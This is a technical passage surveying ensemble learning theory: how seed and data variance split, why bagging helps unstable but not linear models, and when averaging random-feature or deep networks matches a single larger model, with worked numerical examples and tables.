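Changing the seed is almost useless when most of the variance comes from the training data, but nearly as good as collecting new data when most of it comes from the seed. A single network trained on ten data sets combined would also have a lower data variance than a network trained on one.

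The split hides one complication. A certain seed might add a degree to the forecast whatever the data set, or it might add a degree with A and subtract one with B. The second is an interaction between seed and data, and Neal and colleagues' formula counts it as seed variance. Applying the same law with the seed held fixed first would count it as data variance. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the interaction a term of its own. If the builder chooses k_S seeds and k_D independent data sets and trains a network for every combination, the average has variance

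$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f) = \frac{V_S}{k_S} + \frac{V_D}{k_D} + \frac{V_{SD}}{k_S k_D}$$

where V_S and V_D are the variances due to the seed alone and the data alone. Either kind of averaging reduces the interaction V_SD. For a fixed number of networks, the best ratio of data sets to seeds is V_D/V_S.

Adlam and Pennington calculated these terms for a simplified network that keeps its random first-layer weights and trains only the last layer. When the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, the interaction grows without limit and the error peaks sharply. Averaging over either seeds or data sets can remove this peak. Adding seeds was typically the more efficient use of computing for narrow networks, and adding data sets was for wide ones. Adlam and Pennington, like *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), use "bagging" to mean averaging over freshly drawn data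 sets, so both sets of formulas predict a larger improvement than bootstrap samples can give.

Neal and colleagues measured seed variance and data variance in image classifiers with a single hidden layer, training 100 networks at each width. Once the networks had more than enough weights to fit their data, the seed variance fell as width increased. The data variance rose slowly, then levelled off, and made up most of the total variance. A deep ensemble of such networks would average away the seed variance but keep the larger data variance. However, the size of the data variance is uncertain because they used bootstrap samples instead of fresh data. The pattern also changed when they varied the number of layers instead of the width, so it is a poor guide to deep networks.

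### From probabilities to classes

A classifier's probabilities are numbers, so all of these formulas apply to them, but users usually care about how often the classifier chooses the wrong class. In 1996 Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh published a formula that connects errors in the probabilities to how often the chosen class is wrong. Brown and colleagues explain it in *Diversity Creation Methods*.

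Take a single measurement x and two classes. As x increases, class a becomes less probable and class b more so, and the best possible classifier switches from a to b at the point where they are equally probable. Even this classifier makes some mistakes, because the classes overlap. Their rate is the Bayes error, and no ensemble can reduce it. A network estimates the probabilities slightly wrongly, so it switches a little too early or too late and chooses the less probable class for inputs in between. This produces an added error, proportional to the variance of the network's estimates. If the ensemble averages the members' probabilities,

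$$\text{added error of ensemble} = \text{added error of one member} \times \frac{1 + \delta(M-1)}{M}$$

where δ is the correlation between the members' errors in estimating the probabilities. The fraction equals δ + (1 − δ)/M, the same factor as for the variance of an average.

If the Bayes error is 5% and each member is wrong on 9% of inputs, the added error is 4%. Averaging ten members with δ = 0.5 reduces the added error to 2.2%, for a total error of 7.2%. This removes 45% of the added error but only a fifth of all errors. With δ = 0, the total error would be 5.4%.

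The derivation assumes that the estimation errors average to zero, that they are independent and identically distributed across the classes, and that every member's errors have the same variance. It also assumes that the true probabilities rise or fall steadily near the boundary. Because the first assumption rules out shared bias, the formula describes borderline inputs, where small random errors tip the decision, and not inputs that most networks get confidently wrong, such as a blurred photograph. Brown and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold in practice, though later work by Fabio Roli and Giorgio Fumera dropped some of them, including equal weights.

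### A guarantee for log loss but not for the error rate

Log loss, or cross-entropy, scores a classifier by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. If one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.693.

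Averaging probabilities cannot raise the log loss above the members' average loss. The function −ln p is convex, so a straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the curve. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average probability is therefore at most the average of the members' losses. This holds on every input, and therefore for the expected loss, regardless of how accurate or independent the members are. If the members are identical, the two losses are equal.

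The same guarantee holds for the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the others). The ambiguity decomposition applies to each class separately, so the gain over the average member equals the variance of the members' probabilities. McAfee and Barnes use that variance as a measure of uncertainty because a forecaster can calculate it before knowing the outcome.

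The error rate has no such guarantee, because its loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, three members assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 to the correct class. Averaging gives 0.467, which has a log loss of 0.762, lower than the members' average log loss of 0.781. But the ensemble chooses the wrong class whether it votes or averages, even though one member chose the correct one. On inputs like this, the error rate rises from a member average of 67% to 100%.

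*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) extends the contrast between convex losses and the error rate to the effect of adding members. If the members are interchangeable, as networks trained with random seeds are, adding more never raises the expected value of a convex loss. For the error rate, adding members eventually helps on inputs where the answer the ensemble converges to is right and hurts on the rest, as the theory of voting implies.

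If the other class had been correct in the three-member example, the same outputs would have given the members an average error rate of 33% and the ensemble an error rate of zero. One member disagrees with the majority in both cases, but combining the outputs lowers the error when the majority is right and raises it when the majority is wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong errors, no formula based on the outputs alone can give the difference between the ensemble's error and its members' average error, whatever rule is used to combine the members.

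### Why more diversity is not always better

For many other losses, Wood and colleagues found an exact formula in which disagreement always counts in the ensemble's favour:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the members' expected loss when measured against the ensemble's output instead of the correct answer. For squared error, this is the expected ambiguity. The formula also covers log loss and the Poisson loss, which is common in predicting counts, but each loss has its own definitions of bias, variance and diversity and its own rule for combining outputs. Squared error requires the ordinary average, and log loss requires averaging the logits. If two members assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to a class, the ordinary average is 0.835 and averaging the logits gives 0.897. The higher probability is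 better if that class is correct and worse if it is not, so using the matching rule makes the formula exact but does not necessarily make the ensemble more accurate.

When all members belong to one family, diversity can't exceed their average variance, so at best it cancels the variance and leaves the bias and noise. In one experiment, Wood and colleagues trained 30 decision trees (models that predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests) on bootstrap samples of California house prices. The trees' averaged prediction had a mean squared error of 0.30, and the bias was about 0.28, so adding more trees of the same kind could hardly have helped.

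A builder cannot adjust the members' diversity independently of their own errors. Adding independent random noise with a variance of 1 to the output of each of ten members raises the diversity by 0.9 and the members' average squared error by 1, so the ensemble's error rises by 0.1. Brown and colleagues show in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* that the members' variance appears in both the average error and the diversity (or ambiguity) term, so maximising disagreement does not minimise the ensemble's error.

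Wood and colleagues found the same trade-off in networks that read handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units each were considerably more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100. But they made worse predictions, because the smaller networks' higher bias and variance outweighed the extra diversity.

In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple model with linear members exactly and found that large ensembles do better with members that overfit, meaning they fit chance patterns in their training data too closely. A member that performs poorly on its own can suit an ensemble if most of its error is variance that averaging will remove.

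A diversity score is a good guide to the gain from combining models only when the quality of the individual models stays the same. When Wood and colleagues varied only the number of networks in a digit-reading ensemble, diversity accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble reduced the error rate. When they used ten decision trees and varied their depth, which changes the quality of each tree, the figure dropped to 59%.

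## Theory of resampling: why it helps unstable, non-linear models

A deep ensemble averages over seeds but does not remove the data variance. Removing that too would require many independent training sets, and most builders have only one. Bagging imitates the missing sets by drawing bootstrap samples from the available one. How much of the data variance this removes depends on the kind of model, and for some models it removes none.

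### Breiman's argument

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) starts from an ideal case in which a builder can draw any number of independent training sets of N examples and train one model on each. Averaging the outputs of enough such models would remove the variance due to the training data and leave only the bias.

Breiman replaced these sets with bootstrap samples of a single set, using 50 samples for most classifiers and 25 for numerical predictions. If the data set resembles its source, models trained on bootstrap samples should differ in much the same way as models trained on fresh sets. But the average of the bootstrap models still depends on the original set, so bagging helps only if that average changes less from one original set to another than a single model does.

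Breiman concluded that bagging needs an unstable method, one where a small change in the training set can change the model a lot. A stable method has little variance to remove, and bagging can slightly reduce its accuracy because it resamples a data set that only approximates its source. He classed neural networks, decision trees and linear regression with automatic selection of input variables as unstable. He classed k-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the most common class among its k closest training examples, as stable.

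He measured the gains on decision trees. On simulated waveforms, bagging cut the error rate from 29.1% to 19.3%. No classifier can get below 14% on that problem, so bagging removed about two thirds of the avoidable errors. On data about the Space Shuttle's radiators, the error rate fell from 0.062% to 0.014%, and in predicting Boston house prices, the mean squared error fell from 20.0 to 11.6. Ten trees gave most of the benefit on the waveforms, cutting the error rate to 21.8%, and going from 25 trees to 100 lowered it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

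Bagging nearest-neighbour classifiers left the error rate unchanged to the first decimal place on all six data sets Breiman tried. Each training example appears in about 63% of bootstrap samples, so the vote still nearly always goes to the class of the example closest to the test input.

Breiman did not report gains from bagging neural networks. He based his case for bagging them on an earlier paper, in which he described them as unstable. Bagged networks usually also have different random seeds, so some of their gain may come from the seeds rather than the resampling.

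### Why a linear model gains nothing

Bühlmann and Yu (2002) point out in *Analyzing Bagging* that bagging leaves a linear predictor unchanged. The simplest example is the sample mean. Three measured temperatures of 18, 21 and 24 degrees have a mean of 21. Each draw in a bootstrap sample is equally likely to be any of the three, so the bootstrap means also average 21. The same holds for any estimate that adds up a separate contribution from each example, because each example appears once per bootstrap sample on average. Averaging the means of ten independent data sets would cut the variance to a tenth, but averaging the means of even ten thousand bootstrap samples doesn't reduce it.

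Squaring the mean makes the estimate non-linear, and bagging then makes it worse. The squared sample mean is 21² = 441, but the bootstrap means have a variance of 2, so their squares average 441 + 2 = 443. The squared sample mean already overestimates the square of the true mean, on average by the variance of the data divided by N, and bagging nearly doubles this bias. Friedman and Hall (2007) give this as a known case in *On bagging and nonlinear estimation*.

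In a 2000 version of their paper, which Bühlmann and Yu summarise, Friedman and Hall explained why bagging often works. They split a smooth estimator into a linear part and higher-order parts, such as squares and products of the data. They argued, without a full proof, that bagging reduces the variance of the higher-order parts and does not affect the linear part.

The published version replaces this split with a picture of training. The training error is a smooth bowl with random bumps added, and the estimate is the lowest point. Each resample shifts the bumps a little, so averaging over resamples partly cancels their effect. For sine-shaped bumps, averaging multiplies their main effect on the estimate by about 1 − s²/2, where s² is the variance of the bumps' position across resamples. If the bumps are lopsided, averaging introduces a new bias, and if their shape doesn't allow cancellation,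 bagging can increase the variance. The bumpy bowl resembles a network's error surface, but the calculation covers only a single parameter and small shifts, so it can only suggest why networks might benefit.

In a simulation, Friedman and Hall fitted decision trees with 50 end points to 5,000 examples of pure noise, where the right prediction was zero everywhere. The single trees had a variance of 0.0856, and bagging reduced the variance to about 0.009. A tree chooses its splits by comparing many candidates, which makes it a very non-linear function of the data.

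### A hard threshold

Bühlmann and Yu calculated the gain from resampling exactly for a very unstable predictor, which averages N measurements and outputs 1 if the average is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the true mean lies exactly at the threshold, the average of a large sample is equally likely to fall on either side. The output then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and increasing N doesn't reduce the variance.

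The bagged predictor outputs the share of bootstrap samples whose average is at or below the threshold. The bootstrap averages scatter around the sample average about as widely as the sample average scatters around the true mean. Let Z be the number of standard errors by which the sample average exceeds the threshold. The bagged output is then approximately

$$\Phi(-Z)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. If the sample average is one standard error too high, about 16% of the bootstrap averages fall below the threshold and the output is 0.16 instead of 0. If it is one standard error too low, the output is 0.84 instead of 1.

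Since Z has a standard normal distribution, Φ(−Z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. At the threshold, bagging with an unlimited number of bootstrap samples therefore cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12, exactly the same reduction as averaging over three independent data sets. An average over M independent data sets has variance 1/(4M), which keeps falling towards zero as M grows.

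The formula for the variance of an average gives the figures for smaller ensembles. Each bagged member has variance 1/4 and each pair has covariance 1/12, so the correlation ρ between any two members is 1/3.

| Members | Variance with bootstrap samples of one set | Variance with independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.0025 |
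| No limit | 0.083 | 0 |

*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) gives the general rule behind the middle column. For a fixed data set, the resamples are independent draws, so adding more reduces only the variance from the choice of resamples and seeds, much as adding seeds does in a deep ensemble. The remaining 1/12 comes from the data set.

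Nearest-neighbour classifiers show the gap in an extreme form. Suppose that 70% of the cases around some input belong to class A and the rest to class B. The closest example in a fresh data set belongs to A with probability 0.7, so a single classifier is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). A vote over many independent data sets would almost always choose A and be wrong only 30% of the time. A vote over bootstrap samples of one data set returns the class of that set's closest example, so it is still wrong 42% of the time. A method can therefore be stable when the builder resamples one data set but vary greatly between fresh data sets, and bagging removes none of that variance.

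Bagging helps this predictor most when the true mean is at the threshold. It lowers the squared error as long as the true mean is within about 2.3 standard errors of the threshold. Further away, the plain predictor is nearly always right, and softening its output slightly increases the error. Bühlmann and Yu also analysed a predictor whose output bends, rather than jumps, at a point estimated from the data, and bagging hardly improved it. A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its weights, but a small change in the data can lead training to a quite different solution. It isn't obvious which of the two predictors a network resembles more.

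### When bagging raises bias or variance

A simple identity suggests why bagging tends to increase bias. The bagged output equals the original output plus the standard bootstrap estimate of the original's bias. Statisticians normally subtract this estimate to correct for bias, so bagging, as Bühlmann puts it, adds it with the wrong sign.

Buja and Stuetzle, in *Observations on Bagging*, proved a version of this for U-statistics, which generalise averages to functions of several examples at a time. To leading order, bagging increases the squared bias of any such statistic that isn't linear, and often, but not always, reduces its variance. For example, the sample variance (the average squared distance of the data from their mean) is on average 1 − 1/N times the true variance, where N is the number of examples. Bagging multiplies it by the same factor again, which increases the bias but makes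 the estimate vary less. By their formulas, bagging with the ordinary bootstrap lowers the estimate's total squared error if the data follow a normal distribution and raises it if they follow a uniform one.

Bagging the squared mean can increase both bias and variance. It adds a correction proportional to the spread of the sample. In data with a positive mean and a long upper tail, such as incomes, samples with a high mean also tend to have a large spread. The correction is then largest when the estimate is already too high, which increases the variance as well as the bias. Buja and Stuetzle found that when the data are symmetric, no resample size makes bagging the squared mean worthwhile.

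These effects are small, on the order of 1/N², so they matter mainly as counterexamples to the claim that bagging always reduces variance. The theorem defines bias relative to the value the statistic would have with unlimited data, which may differ from the true value. When Buja and Stuetzle fitted step-shaped trees to smooth functions, bagging smoothed the steps and sometimes brought the prediction closer to the true function on average.

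In 2004, Yves Grandvalet argued instead that bagging evens out the influence of the training examples, since even the most influential one is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap samples. This helps if the influential examples are outliers and hurts if they are especially informative.

Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, favour this account and tested Breiman's condition on classifiers that assign a cause of death from interviews with relatives. They averaged 500 models, each trained on a random half of 6,115 cases, and counted how many predictions changed when the training data changed. For a decision tree, removing a single case changed 0.2% of the predictions without averaging and 1.3% with it, partly because the 500 halves are themselves chosen at random. But the tree was much less stable when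 the whole training set was replaced with a bootstrap sample, which changed 31.7% of the predictions without averaging and 12.5% with it. The second test matters more to a builder who worries about having collected an unlucky data set.

In the same study, combining small neural networks trained on 95% of the data stabilized the predictions about as well as combining networks trained on 50%. Apparently a network is so sensitive to its training data that the amount withheld hardly matters.

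### Splitting one data set among the members

Resampling reduces the information each member gets. Friedman and Hall show that a bootstrap sample of N examples carries only about as much information as N/2 distinct ones, because repeating an example increases its weight but adds no information. Consistent with this, averaging trees trained on random halves of the data gave almost the same error in their simulations as averaging trees trained on full bootstrap samples.

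A builder who can't collect more data can still make the training sets independent by dividing the data into separate parts. With N examples and M members, each member gets N/M examples. If a model's variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, each member has M times the variance of a single model trained on everything, and averaging the M members only brings the variance back down to that of the single model. For example, averaging the means of ten equal parts gives the overall mean. Bias usually rises as well, so splitting helps only if a member's variance grows much more slowly than its data shrink.

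When the true mean is exactly at the threshold, Bühlmann and Yu's predictor is equally likely to give either output, whether it is trained on all the data or a tenth of them. Averaging ten predictors trained on separate tenths therefore cuts the variance to a tenth. But if the true mean is two standard errors below the threshold, a model trained on all the data is right 98% of the time. Splitting the data among four members doubles each member's standard error, so the true mean is only one standard error below the threshold and each member is right 84% of the time.

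In *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, Meir calculated the trade-off exactly for linear regression with many inputs. The table applies his formulas to a linear target with 100 inputs, a target variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. The last column uses a formula from Sollich and Krogh for a single model with the best possible weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. The errors exclude the noise in the answers.

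| Examples | One model on all | Average of 2 halves | Average of 4 quarters | One model, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.027 |

Splitting the data in half cuts the error by more than 60% with 120 examples, but the single model beats both splits with 1,000. Meir concluded that the method suits small, noisy data sets.

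Most of that improvement comes from training on fewer examples and has little to do with independence. With 100 weights and 120 examples, the model is close to the peak in error that occurs where a model can only just fit its data exactly. Training one model on 60 examples and discarding the rest would lower the error from 1.25 to 0.78. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) separates the two effects exactly for bagged least squares. Smaller samples move the members away from the peak, and averaging removes the instability of the individual fits. Weight decay also removes the peak, and a single model with well-tuned weight decay beats both splits in both rows.

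Members can also train on random subsets that partly overlap, rather than on identical or fully separate data. Sollich and Krogh worked out when this helps large ensembles of linear models. Smaller samples raise each member's error but also make the members differ more. If the members overfit because their weight decay is too low, the benefit of these differences can outweigh the higher individual errors. In their main example, which has as many training points as inputs and a weight decay one quarter of the best value, withholding about 27% of the data from each member works best. By their formulas, this reduces the ensemble's error from 0.47 to 0.36, the lowest possible with the data, but a single model with the right weight decay reaches the same error. If the members' weight decay is already at or above its best value, withholding data raises the ensemble's error.

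Overlapping subsets are also better than separate ones. Patil, Du and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Bagging in overparameterized learning*, proved for linear models that averaging over random subsets always beats averaging over separate parts, provided the builder chooses the best subset size for each. The reason follows from the ambiguity decomposition and isn't limited to linear models. If many ensembles are each trained on a different random division of the data into quarters, with one member per quarter, averaging all the ensembles can't give a higher squared error than they have on average. The result is an average over random overlapping quarters. Separate quarters make the members independent but limit their number to four, and when the amount of data is fixed, the independence doesn't make up for that limit.

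All of this assumes that the members differ only because their data differ. Sollich and Krogh also added random noise to the training process, to crudely model networks that reach different solutions in different runs. In an ensemble of ten with little training noise, withholding some data from each member still helped. With more noise, the ensemble did best when every member had all the data, because the noise already made the members differ enough. The ensemble could then beat the best single model trained with the same noise. If random starting weights produce that much variation in deep networks, bagging withholds data from each member for no benefit, which would explain why it often fails to improve them.

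## Theory of very large networks: when an ensemble matches one bigger model

Sollich and Krogh set the amount of training noise in their model by hand. In real networks, how much training runs differ depends on network size. Much of the classic theory of ensembles concerns underparameterised models, which have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly. Modern networks are often overparameterised, with enough parameters to reproduce every training label, including incorrect ones.

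Small models make different errors on the training labels, and averaging evens those errors out. If every member fits every training label exactly, so does their average, and the members can differ only on other inputs. Instead of training ten large networks, the builder could also train one network ten times the size.

### Random feature models

Training a deep network is hard to analyse, so most of this theory uses a simpler substitute. A random feature model is a network whose first layer is random and never changes. Each of its W features responds to an input x in a fixed way, for example as φ_j(x) = max(0, v_j · x) with v_j drawn at random. Training sets only the output weights a_j:

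$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{W} a_j\, \varphi_j(x)$$

Adlam and Pennington's simplified network was of this kind. Such a model, with width W and N training examples, is overparameterised if W is greater than N. Many choices of output weights then fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent starting with all of them at zero finds the choice with the smallest sum of squares.

As the width grows, the prediction converges to a limit f_∞(x) that is the same for every draw of the features. This limit depends only on the training data and the kernel k(x, x′), the average product of a random feature's values at x and x′.

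### Why the average matches a wider model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied ensembles whose members share one training set and differ only in their random features. The draw of features plays the role that the random seed plays in a deep ensemble. Their main theorem states that an infinite ensemble of overparameterised members makes the same prediction on every input as one infinitely wide model.

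To see why, split a feature's value at a new input x* into a part that can be predicted from its values at the training inputs and a remainder:

$$\varphi_j(x^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\, \varphi_j(x_i) + e_j$$

The coefficients b_i give the best linear prediction over all the features that might be drawn, so they are the same for every feature and every member. Multiplying by the output weights and adding up the features gives

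$$f(x^*) = \sum_i b_i\, f(x_i) + \sum_j a_j e_j = \sum_i b_i\, y_i + \sum_j a_j e_j$$

The second step works because the member fits every training label y_i exactly. The sum of the b_i y_i is the infinitely wide model's prediction, f_∞(x*), so every member's output contains it. Members differ only in the last sum, and if that sum averages to zero across members, a large ensemble predicts f_∞(x*).

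It does average to zero for Gaussian features, whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The remainders e_j are then independent of the features' values at the training inputs, which determine the output weights. Dern and colleagues claim the same for a much wider range of features, but their proof has a gap. When the features aren't Gaussian, the remainders are only uncorrelated with those values. The output weights depend on the values non-linearly, so the products need not cancel.

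A small counterexample meets Dern and colleagues' conditions. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1. Each feature equals 1 or 2 on that example, with equal probability, and the cube of that value at the new input. Members with two features predict 1, 3.4 or 4, and average 2.95, while the infinitely wide model predicts 3.4. With 200 features per member, the gap shrinks to about 0.003. The theorem is exact for Gaussian features and, in cases like this one, a very good approximation for wide members. In their test, the average of 10,000 models with 200 features each, fitted to six points, looked identical to the infinitely wide model.

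### Equal budgets and small penalties

Nobody can train an infinite ensemble. A builder who can afford MW features has to choose between M members of width W and one model of width MW. Since both have nearly the same expected prediction, the choice turns on variance. Averaging divides a member's variance by M, and widening does almost the same. For Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues give the variance of one model as

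$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x^*)\big) = \frac{r^2(x^*)\, \lVert f_\infty \rVert^2}{W - N - 1}$$

where r²(x*) measures how poorly the training inputs determine a feature's value at x*, and ‖f_∞‖² how complicated a function the labels require. With 12 training examples and 2,000 features in total, ten members of width 200 have a variance only 6% higher than that of the single model. With 200 features in total, ten members of width 20 have 2.7 times the single model's variance. Splitting the budget costs little while each member is still much wider than the data set is large, and a lot when the members can only just fit the data.

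Dern and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared difference between a finite ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features. One term in the bound shrinks as the members get wider, but another does not, so the bound alone doesn't show that the two are close. The comparison of variances is better evidence that they are.

Builders usually add weight decay. In a random feature model, this is a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared output weights, so the members no longer fit the data exactly. Dern and colleagues prove that the difference between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model changes at most in proportion to λ, so a small penalty leaves them nearly equal. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) calculates how the random draw of features changes the average error when the penalty is held fixed. The leading correction is inversely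 proportional to the width, and the calculation loses accuracy when the penalty is small compared with the random variation in the kernel.

An underparameterised member with six features and twelve training examples can reproduce only a six-dimensional part of the twelve labels, and its features determine which part. The average over many members contains some of every part, but on average only half of each. This pulls the ensemble's outputs at the training inputs towards zero, much as a ridge penalty does, which can protect it from fitting noise. Dern and colleagues prove that an infinite ensemble of such members is equivalent to an infinitely wide model with a ridge penalty and a somewhat different kernel. Averaging overparameterised members gives no such protection, because each one reproduces all twelve labels.

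### What disagreement measures

If the members' average prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model, f_∞, then their variance on an input is the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and f_∞. Dern and colleagues conclude that disagreement in an overparameterised ensemble measures how much the prediction would be expected to change with more model capacity.

Builders more often treat disagreement as a sign that the training data contain too little information about an input. The two interpretations coincide for Gaussian features, where the variance is proportional to r²(x*), the uncertainty given by Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method. They differ for other features. Dern and colleagues constructed a case in which the ratio of ensemble variance to r² is 1.8 times as large at one input as at another. Their experiments with max(0, v · x) features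 also showed large deviations between the two quantities.

A system that refers an input to a human when its members disagree can miss errors that the members share. Agreement shows that a wider model would probably give the same answer, which may still be wrong. The variance formula also implies that wider members agree more, including on inputs where f_∞ is wrong. Ten extremely wide random feature models would all make the same mistakes, so the ensemble would provide no redundancy.

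Dern and colleagues tested the theory on the California Housing data, which record house prices and eight facts about each district. With 12 training examples, the difference between a large ensemble of random feature models and the infinitely wide model dropped sharply once the members had more than 12 features. They then trained ordinary networks on 12,000 examples, where a network becomes overparameterised at a width of about 80. As the members grew, the gap between ensembles and one large network again narrowed, though less sharply, and the ensemble's errors became more strongly correlated with the large network's. Ensembles of networks of width 256 were about as accurate as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

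One result did not fit the theory, which predicts that the errors of two large ensembles trained from different starting weights will be about as similar as those of two large single networks. The ensembles' errors were much more similar. Dern and colleagues suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate this. They also used the version of each network that had the best validation score during training, so the networks may not have fitted the training data exactly.

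### One tuned model or several

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) makes a stricter comparison by dividing a fixed total number of features evenly among the members and tuning the ridge penalty separately for each division. It proves that the lowest achievable error rises with the number of members, so one large model is always best. If the penalty is adjusted to keep the bias constant, enlarging a model reduces variance faster than adding members does. An ensemble of smaller models can therefore beat a larger model only if it has more features in total.

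The loss from splitting is often small. When every member is overparameterised and the penalty is small, the error depends, to a first approximation, only on the total number of features. Ruben and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, merging its ten classes into two and splitting 1,024 features among the members. More members always meant a higher error, but the increase was appreciable only once each member had about as many features as there were training examples, or fewer. The ensembles also came close to the best result over a wider range of penalties, which is useful when the penalty can't be tuned well.

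The loss can be large when members are underparameterised, because small members share a bias that averaging cannot remove. Ruben and colleagues estimated how quickly the error on the CIFAR-10 task falls as the total number of features grows. By their formula, a tenfold increase lowers the error by about 21% if only the members' size grows, and by about 11% if their size and number grow equally. If only the number of members grows, the error eventually stops falling.

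The two papers reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. Ruben and colleagues assume that random features behave like Gaussian ones and that the data set and the models are both large. Their result is about the average error when the penalty is tuned, and it covers members of any width. Dern and colleagues compare predictions input by input with little or no penalty, and try to avoid the Gaussian assumption. Neither result addresses the variance that comes from the training data, because all the members share one training set.

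### Networks that learn different features

Both theories keep the features fixed, whereas an ordinary network changes its features during training. Ruben and colleagues suggest that if deep ensembles break their rule, feature learning must be the reason. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) had already described how that could happen. It starts by noting that an object often has several features that are each enough to identify it. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, but a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels.

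The simplest example has two classes. Features v₁ and v₂ each identify class 1, and v₃ and v₄ each identify class 2. In 80% of the inputs, both features of the correct class appear at full strength. Another 10% contain only the first of those two features, and the remaining 10% contain only the second. Every input also contains one feature of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength.

Early in training, a network learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. If it learns v₁ and v₃, it classifies 90% of the training examples correctly. Those examples then have almost no effect on the weights, because training responds mainly to errors. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorises those examples from their incidental noise. It ends with perfect accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

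Another network may learn v₂ instead of v₁. On a new input that contains only v₂, this second network gives class 1 a score of 1, while the first gives class 1 a score of 0 and class 2 at most 0.1. The average of their scores favours class 1. An ensemble's average is right as long as a few members have learned the feature that the input contains. If each member learns either feature with probability 1/2, and an input counts as an error when no member has learned the feature it contains, an ensemble of three fails on 2.5% of inputs and an ensemble of ten on about 0.02%.

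A majority vote would be no more reliable than a single member here. In the terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, a fifth of the inputs have a difficulty of 1/2, so any odd number of voters fails on 10% of all inputs, just as one member does. Averaging works because members with the right feature give a high score and the others give a low one. Two members fail together on 5% of inputs, five times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

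Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a large number of classes, k, with two features per class. The networks have two layers, and gradient descent trains them until they fit the data perfectly. If a share μ of inputs contains only one feature of the correct class at full strength, a single network's error rate is almost certainly between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. An ensemble's error rate is at most 0.001μ, and the number of members it needs grows only slowly with k. So the individual networks are about equally accurate but fail on different inputs.

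The single-network result covers hidden layers with from a small number of units per class up to k per class. Within that range, a wider network still learns only one feature for nearly every class, and an ensemble of narrow networks can beat a wide network that has many more weights than the whole ensemble. Ruben and colleagues' theorem rules out this advantage for ensembles when the features are fixed and the penalty is tuned.

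A single network has enough capacity to learn all the features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that knowledge distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the ensemble's scores, also reduces the new network's error rate to 0.001μ or less. The ensemble's scores reflect the faint traces of the wrong class, and the new network can match them only by learning every feature.

### Experiments on fixed and learned features

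Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary image networks with fixed-feature models, which are linear approximations of networks around their random starting weights (the neural tangent kernel approach). For each kind, they averaged the outputs of ten separately trained models. They also trained the sum of ten models' outputs as one large model, much as negative correlation learning does at κ = 1. The table gives some of their accuracies on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet is a common design for image networks.

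| Model | One model | Average of 10 | Sum of 10 trained as one | One model imitating the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with fixed features | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |

With fixed features, averaging helps, but training everything as one large model helps more, as expected from Ruben and colleagues' theorem. A single model can't successfully imitate the ensemble because it lacks the other members' features. With learned features, averaging works best, and a single model of the original size can recover much of the gain by imitating the ensemble. Training the sum of the networks as one model does worse than training a single network, except for the widest networks. There, training four networks as one gained only 0.3 percentage points over a single network, while averaging ten gained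 3.2.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of ensemble work differently, but weaker evidence that a large network can't match an ensemble. A sum of ten networks is itself an unusual large network, and it may need different training settings from a single network. Ruben and colleagues' theorem applies only when the penalty is tuned for each model size.

To test whether the structure of the data matters, other experiments used artificial data with normally distributed inputs, which contain no separate sufficient features. Ensembles were generally no more accurate than single networks on this data, even though accuracy varied more from seed to seed than it did on CIFAR-100. Random differences between networks are therefore not enough to make an ensemble more accurate.

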